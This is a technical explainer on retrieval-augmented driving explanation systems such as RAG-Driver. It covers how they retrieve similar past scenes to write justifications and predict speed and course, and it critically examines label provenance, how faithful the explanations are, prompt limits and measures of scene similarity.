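# Retrieval-augmented driving explanations: using similar past scenes to justify and predict a car's actions

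## The idea of explaining a driving action by a similar past scene

Retrieval-augmented driving explanation is a technique for making a self-driving system explain its actions in plain sentences. The system stores recorded driving scenes, each with a note of what the car did and why. To explain the car's current action, it finds scenes similar to the present one and adds them, with their notes, to a language model's prompt. The model refers to these earlier explanations when it writes a new one, and it can also predict how the car should move next. The founding example is *RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a system from the University of Oxford.

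In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a car is driving straight ahead at 10.35 metres per second, about 37 km/h, and has just begun to slow. The system retrieves two past scenes in the same format, of which Yuan and colleagues print one. In that scene, another car had also been moving along a road, and a person who watched the recording wrote that it "moves forward then comes to a stop", "because traffic has stopped in front". The system is then asked what the present car is doing, why, and what its speed and direction will be at the next frame. The expected answers repeat that description and reason word for word, followed by a speed of 2.42 metres per second and a turning angle of zero.

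The *action explanation* is the sentence describing what the car is doing, and the *justification* is the sentence giving the reason. Speed and turning angle (course) are *control signals*, the numbers that describe or command the car's motion. The seven speeds in this prompt range from 6.92 to 11.15 metres per second, so none of them indicates a stop. The model has to get the stop from the video, the examples in its prompt, or patterns learned in training, and the finished sentence doesn't show which.

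### What the technique is made of

Older self-driving systems use one part to recognise lane markings, traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars, and another to decide how to respond. An *end-to-end* system uses a single trained network to turn camera images into control signals. This is simpler to build but harder to inspect. An engineer can check whether an older system's traffic-light detector fired, but an end-to-end network represents the light, if at all, as a pattern across thousands of unlabelled internal values.

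A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A *multimodal* language model also takes pictures or video as input. An encoder turns the frames into lists of numbers, and a small additional network converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. Digits are tokens too, so one model can write both "because traffic has stopped in front" and "2.42".

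To find similar scenes in a memory of video, a computer needs a way to measure similarity. It can represent each scene as an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that similar scenes have lists that are close together. With just two numbers per scene, for example, a queue at a red light might be (0.9, 0.2), a queue behind a stopped bus (0.8, 0.3) and an empty motorway (0.1, 0.9). The two queues are close to each other and far from the motorway. Real embeddings are much longer (RAG-Driver's have 1,024 numbers), and people usually cannot say what any one number means.

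*Retrieval-augmented generation* means searching an outside store for relevant material and adding it to a language model's prompt before the model writes. The model then adapts its answer to the examples in the prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. Its weights, the values fixed by training, do not change, so the adaptation lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. In driving, a *retrieved example* is a past scene with its action explanation, justification and control signals.

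Researchers can test the resulting predictions in two ways. An *open-loop test* plays a recording to the model and compares its predictions with what the human driver did. The model's errors don't affect the recording, so if it predicts 10 metres per second where the driver braked to 2.42, the next frame still comes from a car that braked. In a *closed-loop test* the model's actions move the car, usually in a simulator, and the model must handle the results of its own bad predictions. The chip maker NVIDIA gives the example of a lane change. In an open-loop replay, a car in the neighbouring lane may continue along its recorded path even when the model's car cuts in, whereas a closed-loop simulator with reactive traffic can make it respond. Yuan and colleagues tested RAG-Driver only open-loop. They considered closed-loop testing an important step before deployment, but said that scarce data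 and the gap between simulated and real scenes were obstacles.

### Whose reasons the labels record

RAG-Driver's memory comes from BDD-X, the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues built it from about 77 hours of US dashcam video, as described in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). It contains 6,984 clips of about 40 seconds each, with sensor records of the car's speed, course and position. In the published version of the paper, Kim and colleagues count 26,228 annotated actions, an average of 3.8 per clip.

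Kim and colleagues recruited the annotators, who were not the drivers, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They selected people who knew US driving rules and asked each of them to imagine being a driving instructor. Annotators could pause the clip and move back and forth through it. For each action, they marked the start and end, then typed what the driver was doing in one box and why in another. For example, one annotator entered a move to the left lane as the action and "because the school bus in front of it is stopping" as the reason.

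Labels made this way record what an attentive onlooker takes the driver's reason to be, which may not be the actual reason. Someone who can rewind a clip knows how the manoeuvre ended, which the driver did not. The driver may also have had reasons that no forward-facing camera picks up, such as a passenger's request or a car in the mirror. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and call their own labels post-hoc rationalisations. They argue that visible evidence usually explains the action anyway. For example, a turn-right sign accounts for a right turn whatever the driver was thinking. That seems fair for ordinary driving, and in most traffic the onlooker is probably right.

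Kim and colleagues measured how far onlookers agree by having two workers annotate each of 998 clips and comparing their sentences with CIDEr, a score that rises as two texts share wording and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. Where the two workers had marked roughly the same stretch of video, their justifications scored 97.49 against each other, while randomly chosen ones scored 28.39. The more telling comparison covers 165 stretches where both workers had described the action identically. Their justifications for these stretches scored 200.72, while a justification taken from a different video with the same action description scored 136.72.

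A reason borrowed from another scene only because the action matches scores about two thirds of the human figure. Cars slow down for a small number of reasons, so the same words recur in the justifications. "Traffic" occurs 7,486 times in the roughly 26,000 justifications, and "light" 6,116 times. This is encouraging for a technique that gives the model reasons from other scenes, because those reasons will often fit. But they will also often score well when nothing has checked them against the road ahead.

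Another way to collect reasons is to have the driver talk while driving. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) introduced a dataset of 9.5 hours on London roads with the driver's own live audio commentary. The speaker cannot rewind and does not know what is about to happen, so these reasons are given closer to the decision. However, the dataset is small and its language is limited, with 491 driving sequences and a vocabulary of 34 words, compared with 1,668 words for the training justifications in BDD-X. Live commentary is also still a driver's report on herself, and does not show what goes on inside a machine.

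### Introspective explanation and rationalisation

The rest of the subject depends on a distinction Kim and colleagues drew between introspective explanations and rationalisations. An *introspective explanation* draws on the system's internal state and represents the causal relation between the system's input and the car's behaviour. A *rationalisation* justifies the behaviour after the fact. In their view, a rationalisation can help people accept a self-driving car, but it is less useful to someone who wants to understand what causes the car's behaviour or to communicate with the car about its actual state.

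They also tried to build both. Their controller, the network that predicts acceleration and change of course, has an attention map: a set of weights over regions of the image, summing to one, which sets how much each region contributes. A second network writes the explanation and has a map of its own. To make the writer introspective, they added a penalty during training for any difference between the maps,

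$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\left(\log \alpha^c_{t,i} - \log \alpha^j_{t,i}\right)$$

where $\alpha^c_{t,i}$ is the controller's weight on region $i$ at time $t$, $\alpha^j_{t,i}$ is the writer's weight on the same region, and $\lambda_a$ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose that an image has only two regions, a stopped car and the kerb, and that the controller puts 0.9 on the car and 0.1 on the kerb. A writer that splits its attention evenly incurs 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms, before the multiplication by $\lambda_a$. A writer with the same 0.9 and 0.1 incurs nothing. Setting $\lambda_a$ to zero gives the rationalising version, which still receives the controller's predicted acceleration and course. It has access to what the car will do and is free to find a reason anywhere in the picture.

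In one clip, the controller's attention fell on the vehicle in front. The introspective versions produced "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalising version produced "because it's turning to the right". The gap was much smaller across the 250 clips for which human judges rated explanations. A majority of judges found 66.0% of the introspective explanations correct, against 64.0% of the rationalisations, a difference of five clips. A stricter introspective version, which used the controller's attention map directly, came last at 62.4%.

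This experiment has two limitations. First, attention is an imperfect indicator of cause, because a region can receive attention without affecting the output, and Kim and colleagues left filtering out such regions to future work. Second, the judges rated whether an explanation was correct for the scene, and a good rationalisation can pass that test without giving the actual cause of the action. Their ratings were therefore unlikely to show a large advantage for introspection, even if one existed.

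Retrieval moves the explanation another step away from the network's own decision. The justification that RAG-Driver places in its prompt is an onlooker's interpretation of a human driver's action in a different scene. It may explain very well why cars usually slow down in such situations, but its quality doesn't show whether it has anything to do with why the network lowered the speed in this case.

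### Why look scenes up at all

The case for retrieval began with a shortage of driving scenes annotated with explanations, which take people time to write. Yuan and colleagues had 16,803 question-and-answer items from BDD-X for training, compared with 3 million captioned videos for the general stage that taught their model to connect video with language. Storing annotated scenes in a memory makes more use of each one, because the system can consult it again whenever a similar scene comes up.

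The second difficulty was transfer to new places. ADAPT, a strong earlier model for driving explanations, scored 247.5 on CIDEr for its action explanations on BDD-X, but 22.3 on a set of London clips narrated by a professional driving instructor. The London set has only 58 items, and because CIDEr measures shared wording, part of the drop may come from a British instructor phrasing things differently from American annotators. But phrasing alone probably doesn't explain a drop this large.

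The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on data from the new place, but Yuan and colleagues object that this is prohibitively expensive and risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Adding scenes to a memory avoids both problems because it doesn't change the model's weights. The objection about expense is weaker than it sounds for a model of their size, since their own fine-tuning took six hours on eight processors. It is stronger for larger models, or for a system that would need retraining for every city. In their main London test, the memory still held only US scenes, so the test gives evidence of how well old examples transfer to a new place, but not of how much local ones would add.

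### Driving models that write a reason first

Much of the field has since gone a different way. A *driving VLA* (vision-language-action model) takes camera images and produces text along with either a trajectory (a series of future positions for the car) or control signals. In 2025 and 2026 it became common for these models to write out their reasoning before the trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from NVIDIA, calls this text a "Chain of Causation" and trains the model on reasons produced by a mix of automatic labelling and human checking. A typical output reads "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side."

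*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes two other models of this kind, AutoVLA and ORION. AutoVLA writes a structured chain of reasoning, then generates movement tokens in the same sequence. ORION works through several rounds of questions and answers, but its planner receives a summary embedding instead of the text. The paper lists the inputs to these models as camera frames, the car's recent motion and textual context such as driving instructions. None of them retrieves past scenes, so they have to learn how to explain their actions during training.

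When NVIDIA released the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1 in January 2026, it was a teacher for smaller models and not meant to run in the car, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026). By November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) had introduced a version for the car, the 2-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Edge, which writes its reasoning only when needed and skips it in routine driving. A passenger who asks about a routine moment would then have no reasoning from that moment to consult.

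The text may not make the driving better. The same month, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reported that a camera-only driving model with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Alpamayo 1's size, outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own closed-loop simulator. This is the developers' own result in one simulator, but if it holds up, good driving does not need a large reasoning model, and the reason to generate text has to be its usefulness to people.

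Any such sentence, with or without retrieval, raises three questions. The first is whether it is *accurate*, meaning that what it says about the scene and the action is true. In one of Yuan and colleagues' own clips, RAG-Driver attributed the car's slowing to a stop sign that did not exist. The second is whether it is *faithful*, meaning that the reason it states helped to produce the action. Traffic may really have stopped in front while the model predicted 2.42 for some other reason, and Manalu and colleagues found that the written reasoning of current driving VLAs is only weakly coupled to the trajectory. The third is whether it is safe to rely on. People respond to whether an explanation is *plausible*, meaning that they find it convincing, and a passenger who is not watching the road would find "Because traffic has stopped in front" just as convincing when the road is clear.

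## How RAG-Driver works, from video to explanation and control signal

In RAG-Driver, each query passes through a video encoder, a retriever that picks two scenes from the memory, and a language model that writes the answers.

### From camera frames to tokens

The input is a short video and a record of the car's motion. Yuan and colleagues sample eight evenly spaced frames from the video and shrink each to 224 by 224 pixels. The motion record covers speed, acceleration, course and curvature (how tightly the car's path bends). Each of these four signals has seven past values, or 28 numbers in all, according to *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later system that reuses RAG-Driver's processed data.

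RAG-Driver uses an existing video encoder, LanguageBind, which its developers had trained to give a video and its caption similar embeddings. Yuan and colleagues kept it frozen, so its weights didn't change during their own training. The encoder cuts the frames into small patches and outputs 2,048 lists of 1,024 numbers for each video, or 256 lists per frame.

The language model is Vicuna 1.5 7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 with seven billion weights and extra training in following instructions. It represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, so the video lists are too short for it. A small network, the projector, converts them:

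$$f_p(z) = \mathrm{GELU}\left(W_2 \cdot \mathrm{GELU}\left(W_1 \cdot z\right)\right)$$

Here $z$ is a list of numbers from the encoder, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the projector's tables of weights, learned in training. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. After this step, a piece of video takes a place in the prompt as a word does.

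### How the retriever learns what counts as similar

The encoder outputs about two million numbers for one video, which is too many to compare across thousands of stored scenes, so the retriever starts from a single list of 1,024 numbers. Zhang and colleagues get such a list by averaging the encoder's 2,048 lists, and the sizes that Yuan and colleagues give are consistent with the same step. Averaging keeps a general impression of the video but loses much of the detail about where and when things appeared. A second small network turns these 1,024 numbers and the 28 motion numbers into the scene's embedding, which also has 1,024 numbers.

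Yuan and colleagues trained this network with a *triplet loss*, which is computed on three scenes at a time: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ that should be close to the anchor, and a negative $n$ that should be further away.

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \text{margin},\ 0\right)$$

The function $d$ is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two embeddings, and the margin is 0.5. Suppose the positive is 0.8 from the anchor and the negative is 1.1 away. The loss is 0.8 − 1.1 + 0.5 = 0.2. The positive is closer by only 0.3, which is less than the margin, so training continues to move the positive closer to the anchor and the negative farther away. If the negative were 1.4 away, the sum would be −0.1, so the loss would be zero and this triplet would no longer change the network.

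Everything then depends on which scenes serve as positives and which as negatives. Yuan and colleagues chose them by comparing the action explanations and justifications that people had written for the scenes. Their measure was *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency), an old method from text search that gives more weight to words that few texts contain. In its usual form, a word's weight in a text is

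$$\text{tf} \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}}$$

where tf is how often the word occurs in that text, $N$ is the number of texts and df is the number of texts that contain the word. Imagine 1,000 scene descriptions. If "the" occurs in all of them, its weight is log(1), or zero. If "light" occurs in 250, its weight is log(4), about 1.4, and if "bus" occurs in only 10, its weight is log(100), about 4.6. Two descriptions that both mention a bus therefore come out as much more alike than two that both mention a light, other things being equal.

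In RAG-Driver, scenes count as similar when people describe them in similar words. This suits the system, which needs past scenes whose descriptions are likely to fit the present one. But it also makes the similarity score depend on accidents of wording. "The car brakes for a red light" and "the vehicle slows at a traffic signal" could describe the same event, yet they share only "the" and "a", so TF-IDF would rate them as almost unrelated. "The car turns left at the light" and "the car turns right at the light" differ by one word and would probably be rated as very similar.

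The retriever needs these texts only in training. On the road, the current scene has no description yet, because the system is meant to produce one. The network has to use video and motion data to identify stored scenes that people would have described in the same way. Yuan and colleagues report better results from this hybrid search than from matching on video alone.

To search the memory, the system switches to a different measure, *cosine similarity*:

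$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{|q|\,|m|}$$

Here $q$ is the present scene's embedding and $m$ is a stored scene's. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two embeddings, whereas the Euclidean distance used in training also depends on their lengths, so the two measures can rank stored scenes differently. For example, if the present scene is at (1, 0) and two stored scenes are at (3, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the second is closer by Euclidean distance (0.63 against 2), but the first has the higher cosine similarity (1 against 0.8). The two measures always rank scenes in the same order if every embedding has length one. Zhang and colleagues scale their embeddings to length one when they train SafeAuto's retriever. RAG-Driver's formulas include no such step, so some of its searches may return scenes that rank lower by the distance used in training.

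The search takes little computation. Comparing one scene with 16,803 others takes about 17 million multiplications, while generating a single token with Vicuna takes billions. The system always retrieves the two highest-scoring scenes, however low their scores. Even on a road unlike anything in the memory, it adds two examples to the prompt without marking them as poor matches.

### The printed prompt, piece by piece

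Yuan and colleagues print the prompt for the slowing car at 10.35 metres per second. It opens with a fixed instruction, the same for every scene, which describes a chat with an assistant for autonomous driving and asks for helpful, detailed and polite answers. The two retrieved examples come next, and the present scene comes last. Each scene starts with a slot for its video, followed by the motion record. These are the records for the printed example and the present scene, oldest value first:

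| Signal | Retrieved scene | Present scene |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 7.05, 9.68, 8.51, 4.56, 6.79, 6.62, 5.91 | 8.38, 7.98, 6.92, 8.46, 10.09, 11.15, 10.35 |
| Acceleration | 1.17, 0.84, −2.56, 0.54, 0.24, −0.18, −0.83 | 0.17, −0.67, 0.17, 0.54, 0.48, 0.57, −1.42 |
| Curvature | 0, 0.03, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Course | 0, −3.86, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.73, 0, 0 |

Both cars are going almost straight, and both records end with the car braking. The match is otherwise loose, because the retrieved car had already slowed to 4.56 metres per second and sped up again, while the present car had been gaining speed until the last reading.

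After the numbers, the prompt includes questions about what the car is doing and why. The answers are already filled in for the retrieved scene, and the model has to write them for the present scene. A third question, included only for the present scene, is what the control signal will be at the next frame. Yuan and colleagues describe their examples as demonstrating the whole process, including control prediction, but the printed example stops after the justification. The model could copy a description and a reason from it, but not a next speed.

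The prompt doesn't state how far ahead the next frame is, and because the eight frames are spread evenly over each video, the gap between them grows with the video's length. The motion record gives a rough estimate. Between the fourth and fifth readings, the present car went from 8.46 to 10.09 metres per second while its acceleration was about 0.5 metres per second squared, which would take about three seconds. The same calculation for the other neighbouring pairs gives 1.6 to 4.3 seconds. This spread shows that the method is crude, but a gap of a few seconds seems likely. The expected answer also suggests this, because slowing from 10.35 to 2.42 metres per second takes about a second even in an emergency stop, and considerably longer in normal braking.

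The model's last answer is therefore a speed for an unspecified moment, probably seconds away. A car's speed controller makes many small adjustments every second, so it could not use this answer directly.

It is also unclear exactly what the model has to predict. The video has eight frames, and the motion record has seven readings, which Zhang and colleagues say exclude the current frame. If "the next frame" means the one after the seventh reading, it could be the eighth frame of the video, which the model has already seen. The task would then be partly to judge the car's speed from pictures taken at that moment. Yuan and colleagues describe the task as forecasting, but the frame and reading counts are consistent with either interpretation.

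### The order of the answers

Each token that Vicuna writes depends on everything that comes before it:

$$P(x_{n+1:L} \mid z_{1:n}) = \prod_{l=n+1}^{L} P_\theta(x_l \mid x_{1:l-1}, z_{1:n})$$

In this formula, $z_{1:n}$ is the prompt, including the video, $x_l$ is the token at position $l$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The model writes the action explanation first, then the justification, then the speed and course. When it writes "2.42", its context already contains "the car moves forward then comes to a stop" and "because traffic has stopped in front".

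Because the model writes its reason before the speed, the reason can influence the speed. If the speed came first, the justification could only be a rationalisation. But the model could still ignore its own sentences and work out the speed from the video and motion record, which remain in the prompt. Mistakes can also spread. If the model wrongly describes the car as speeding up, that description can affect the reason and speed it gives next.

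During training, the model learns to predict speed after reading an annotator's description, which is usually right, but on the road it reads a description it generated itself.

### Training the language model

Yuan and colleagues trained the system in two stages, both times to maximize the probability of the correct next token. In the first stage, they kept the encoder and Vicuna fixed and trained only the projector, with one pass through the 3 million captioned videos. The projector learned to turn video into lists that Vicuna could use.

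In the second stage, Yuan and colleagues trained Vicuna itself to answer the three questions, making two passes through the 16,803 BDD-X items. Each item's prompt included two retrieved examples, so the model learned to use examples as it learned to explain driving. When they trained a version without examples and added them only at test time, its scores for both kinds of sentence fell to zero. They also give a mathematical account in which examples change the model's output by acting like a temporary update to its weights.

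Speeds are harder to learn this way than sentences. The training objective treats digits like words, so any wrong token counts as wrong, however close it is in value. If the true speed is 12.46, then 12.47 and 92.46 each have one wrong digit. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with the ordinary objective and sampled 200 speed predictions for one scene whose true speed was 12.46. The predictions formed two peaks, whereas a good estimator would have produced one around the true value. For SafeAuto, they changed the objective so that near misses are penalized less than distant ones and the leading digits count for more. Yuan and colleagues knew of the problem and relied on fine-tuning with driving data to reduce it. They suggested other ways of representing numbers as future work.

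The memory is BDD-X's training split, so every example retrieved at test time is a scene the model has already been trained to describe. Retrieval can supply a relevant scene, but it adds no driving experience beyond what training covered.

Anyone who wants to reproduce the system exactly will find small conflicts in the published details. Yuan and colleagues process four items at a time on each of eight processors and combine two steps, which makes a batch of 64, but they give the batch size as 128. They also give two figures for the number of layers in the retriever's network, three and four, and two for its training passes, 300 and 200. Zhang and colleagues count 16,390 training conversations in the data they took from RAG-Driver, 413 fewer than the original figure. The code is the natural place to settle these questions, and Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists it as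 public under the Apache 2.0 licence.

### Whether a scene can retrieve itself in training

During training, the system searches the memory for examples to go with each scene, but the memory also contains that scene. Because a scene's cosine similarity with itself is 1, the highest possible, it will rank first in its own search unless it is excluded. The prompt will then contain the sentences the model is supposed to learn to write, and the model could get a perfect score by copying them without looking at the video. Copying would fail on test scenes, because they aren't in the memory and the copied sentences would come from a different scene.

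Yuan and colleagues state no rule against self-retrieval, in which a scene's own record is retrieved as an example. The instructions for AI-secure's *SafeAuto* code, which builds on RAG-Driver's, don't include one either, although they confirm that the database contains only training data. In the printed prompt, the first example's motion record differs from that of the present scene, which is weak evidence that self-retrieval doesn't happen. If the present scene came from the test set, its own record could not have been retrieved.

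Excluding the scene itself would not entirely solve the problem. Kim and colleagues' clips contain 3.8 annotated actions on average, so one clip can supply several training items. Two items from the same traffic queue could easily have similar video, similar speeds and nearly the same justification. To prevent that kind of copying, a developer would have to exclude every item from the same clip.

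### The limits in 2024 and what later systems changed

Prompt size was one of the main constraints on RAG-Driver, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2024. Its language model, Vicuna, can handle at most 4,096 tokens at once, and they estimate that each example takes about 1,800. Two examples would leave only about 500 tokens for the instruction, the present scene and the answers, which is too little because the present scene includes its own video.

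The examples are probably shorter than that. Yuan and colleagues give the length of a video as both 2,048 and 1,024 tokens. At 2,048 tokens each, three videos would need 6,144, which exceeds the 4,096-token limit. At 1,024 each, they would need 3,072 and leave 1,024 for all the text, which is tight but possible. Neither figure leaves room for a third example.

The other constraint was that the model took about four seconds to produce an answer. A car travelling at 10.35 metres per second covers about 41 metres in that time, and a driver who had just begun to brake for a queue might have stopped before the explanation appeared. Yuan and colleagues call their goal a "driving commentator", and with this delay, commentary is a more realistic use than control.

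They also suspected that eight frames were too few for the model to understand a video properly, and that this contributed to its false statements. If the frames are two or three seconds apart, a pedestrian can step off the kerb and back on between them.

Later retrieval systems have eased some of these limits, mostly by changing the task. SafeAuto changes the retriever and the way the model learns numbers, but it keeps Vicuna 1.5 7B, the eight frames and, on BDD-X, the two examples, so it has the same shortage of space. Zhang and colleagues found that one example was almost as good as two for describing the action, although more examples helped with justifications. *RAD* (2025) retrieves front-view still images to help a vision-language model choose what it calls meta-actions. A still image takes up far less space than a video. SafeAuto's encoder represents an image as 256 lists of numbers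 and a video as 2,048. In *RealDrive*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) use retrieval to initialise a diffusion model, a kind of network that builds its output by refining a rough version step by step. A planner of that kind produces trajectories, so its retrieved examples don't have to share limited prompt space with words, but it can't replace a system that explains its actions in sentences.

A newer language model would remove the space limit more directly. Meta's Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000 tokens, enough for about 70 examples of 1,800 tokens each. The time limit is harder to avoid because the model must process every added example before writing its first word. A retrieval system could still save time by writing explanations only when they are needed, as Alpamayo 2 Edge does with its reasoning.

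## What makes two driving scenes similar

No two driving scenes are identical, so a system that looks for similar ones has to count some differences and ignore others. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) quotes a general definition of *scenario distance* from research on testing self-driving cars. The distance $d(F_n, F_m)$ measures how much scenes $n$ and $m$ differ on their selected features, $F_n$ and $F_m$, and is zero if those features are identical. Other features can vary without changing the distance. If speed is the only selected feature, a scene of a car passing a school at 50 km/h is at distance zero from a scene of a car crossing an empty industrial estate at the same speed.

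Whoever builds the retriever decides which differences matter, either by naming the features or by choosing the data from which a network learns them. A junction filmed twice from the same spot, once with a red light and once with a green one, is a hard test of that decision. The two scenes are almost identical, but the car has to stop in one and may drive on in the other. Using one scene's explanation for the other would get both the action and the reason wrong. A good definition of similarity separates these scenes but groups a red light on a sunny avenue with a red light on a wet street at night, even though those look very different.

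The published comparisons of retrieval methods measure wording or driving performance over many scenes and don't isolate this pair, so we have to infer from each method's design how it would treat the pair.

### Likeness of images

The simplest method is to compare embeddings of the camera footage. By this measure, two views of the same junction will be very close even if the traffic light is red in one and green in the other. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) give this example in *VLADriver-RAG*, noting that visual matching confuses traffic-light phases because the background stays the same while the meaning changes.

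RAG-Driver shrinks each frame to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves the encoder little detail. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, it covers about 58 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so each pixel spans about 26 centimetres. The lens of a US traffic light is 20 or 30 centimetres across, so the colour that determines what the car should do fills only one or two of the frame's roughly 50,000 pixels. RAG-Driver's retriever probably averages the encoder's output over the whole video, which would dilute this information further.

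A traffic light also has effects that are easier to detect than the light itself, such as a row of glowing brake lights or traffic crossing from the side. These effects help distinguish red-light scenes from green-light ones on a busy road, but on an empty road the scenes differ only in the light.

### Likeness of written descriptions

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) searches by text instead. Its system drives in Highway-env, a simple traffic simulator that supplies every vehicle's position and speed, so it needs no camera. A program puts this information into standard sentences about the road, the system's own car and the vehicles around it. The system turns this description into an embedding and finds the stored descriptions closest to it. Each stored description comes with a written chain of reasoning that led to a suitable decision in that scene, and the system puts both in the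 language model's prompt.

Wen and colleagues started the memory with five human-written examples and let it grow as the system drove. They tested prompts with one, three or five examples, drawn from memories of 5, 20 and 40 examples. When the prompt takes five examples from a memory of five, every search returns the whole memory, so the definition of similarity doesn't affect which examples the model gets.

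A text search can distinguish red from green only if the template has a sentence about traffic lights. Otherwise, the red-light and green-light descriptions are identical, and so are their embeddings. Even with such a sentence, the descriptions differ by only one word. If each contained 40 different words and the embedding only recorded which words occur, their cosine similarity would be 39/40, or 0.975. Modern text embeddings are more sophisticated, but one word in a long description can still have little effect on them.

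Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) report some evidence of this problem in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, which describes a system called CPW-Drive. They ran a text search for a scene with one car ahead in the same lane, one ahead in the left lane and one behind in the right lane. The top three results all had the right number of cars, but often in the wrong places. Bi and colleagues suggest that the template causes this, because each car adds one similar sentence. Scenes with equal numbers of cars therefore produce texts of similar length and structure, and the few words that give lanes and distances have little effect on the results.

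That is a single example, chosen by people proposing a different method. Their driving tests support the same point more broadly. In the densest simulated traffic, the system completed 61.0% of runs without a collision with text search and 72.0% with their method on the same memory.

A two-step search might do better. A quick comparison of embeddings would produce a shortlist, and a language model would then read the shortlisted descriptions and choose from them. The model would have a good chance of detecting a conflict such as "red" in one description and "green" in another. However, it could only choose from the shortlist, and this second step would add a delay before every decision.

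### Video combined with motion

RAG-Driver's retriever is trained on the wording of human descriptions and compares motion as well as video. It can use both the descriptions and the motion to separate the red light from the green one. Annotators would write that one car stops for a red light and the other drives through on green, and the motion differs because a driver approaching a red light slows down.

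The car's motion record only helps once the driver has reacted. A car 80 metres from the junction, travelling at a steady 12 metres per second, has the same record whether the light is red or green, so the network must rely on the few pixels that show the light. By the time the record shows braking, the most useful moment for retrieving a red-light example may have passed.

Yuan and colleagues compared this hybrid search with a search on video embeddings alone, using the BDD-X test scenes. They also trained a version without any examples. In the table, higher is better for CIDEr, which measures shared wording, and lower is better for the errors.

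| How the system found its examples | Action CIDEr | Justification CIDEr | Speed error (m/s) | Course error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 222.1 | 58.9 | 0.67 | 5.61 |
| Video only | 222.1 | 83.1 | 0.78 | 5.61 |
| Video and motion (hybrid) | 260.9 | 109.1 | 0.69 | 4.48 |

Hybrid search raises the justification score from 83.1 to 109.1. Yuan and colleagues think visual search favours examples that look like the present scene over examples that demonstrate the right reasoning.

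The action score and course error in the video-only row are suspicious because they exactly match those in the row without examples, although the other results in the two rows differ. Separately trained models could produce one such match by chance, but two look more like a copying error. If so, the real figures for video-only search are unknown, and the apparent fall in course error from 5.61 to 4.48 degrees is not evidence that hybrid search beats visual search, though the justification scores don't have this problem.

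Even those scores don't show what caused the improvement, because the hybrid retriever has both extra data (the motion record) and extra training on the wording of human descriptions. A retriever trained to find scenes with similar wording should also do well on a test of shared wording, so part of the gain may come from familiar phrasing rather than from better matching of the reasons the car slowed.

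Training the retriever on different scenes can change this kind of similarity without changing the language model. When Yuan and colleagues added London scenes to the retriever's training, the justification score in London rose from 17.1 to 19.0, and the action score from 48.9 to 52.1. Both remained far below the scores on US roads.

### Graphs of road users and lanes

Another approach replaces the image with a diagram of the traffic. VLADriver-RAG uses a graph whose nodes are the system's own car, nearby vehicles, signs, traffic lights and lanes, each stored with its state. Links record relations, such as which vehicle is ahead of which, and whether something constrains the car or is just part of the surroundings. The graph omits weather and buildings, so the red light on the sunny avenue and the one on the wet street can be represented almost identically.

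Zhao and colleagues train a network to turn such graphs into embeddings, using a distance called Graph-DTW, from *VistaScenario* (2024), as the training target. Graph-DTW first compares single moments. It pairs the road users in one scene with those in the other so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible, adding blank nodes if one scene has fewer vehicles. It also compares each vehicle's neighbours, because a car two places ahead can affect what happens next.

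The next step is *dynamic time warping* (DTW), which lines up two sequences that unfold at different speeds:

$$L(x,y) = D(x,y) + \min\{L(x-1,y),\ L(x,y-1),\ L(x-1,y-1)\}$$

Here $D(x,y)$ is the difference between moment $x$ of one scene and moment $y$ of the other, and $L(x,y)$ is the smallest total difference of any alignment up to that point. The distance between the scenes is the final total divided by the number of moments in the longer scene.

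Suppose the only feature is the gap to the car in front. In one scene the gap is 30, 20 and then 10 metres, and in the other it is 30, 30, 20 and 10. Comparing the moments in order gives differences of 0, 10 and 10 metres, with one moment left over. Dynamic time warping (DTW) can pair the first scene's 30 with both 30s in the second, which reduces the total difference to zero. The two scenes then count as the same manoeuvre, started one moment later in the second.

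This flexibility can hide a dangerous difference. A gap of 30, 30, 30, 20, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10 metres also has a distance of zero from the first scene, although the car is closing in about a third as fast. Graph-DTW needs speeds among its features to tell the two apart. *VistaScenario* includes them when it compares scenes by driving risk, giving each vehicle three numbers:

$$f = \left(\frac{v}{\Delta r},\ \frac{v - v_{\text{ego}}}{\Delta r},\ \frac{v^2 - v_{\text{ego}}^2}{\Delta r}\right)$$

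In this formula, $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_{\text{ego}}$ is the speed of the system's own car and $\Delta r$ is the distance between them. The features increase as vehicles get closer, and the third uses squared speeds, as the formula for braking distance does. According to *VistaScenario*, a developer can replace these features for other purposes.

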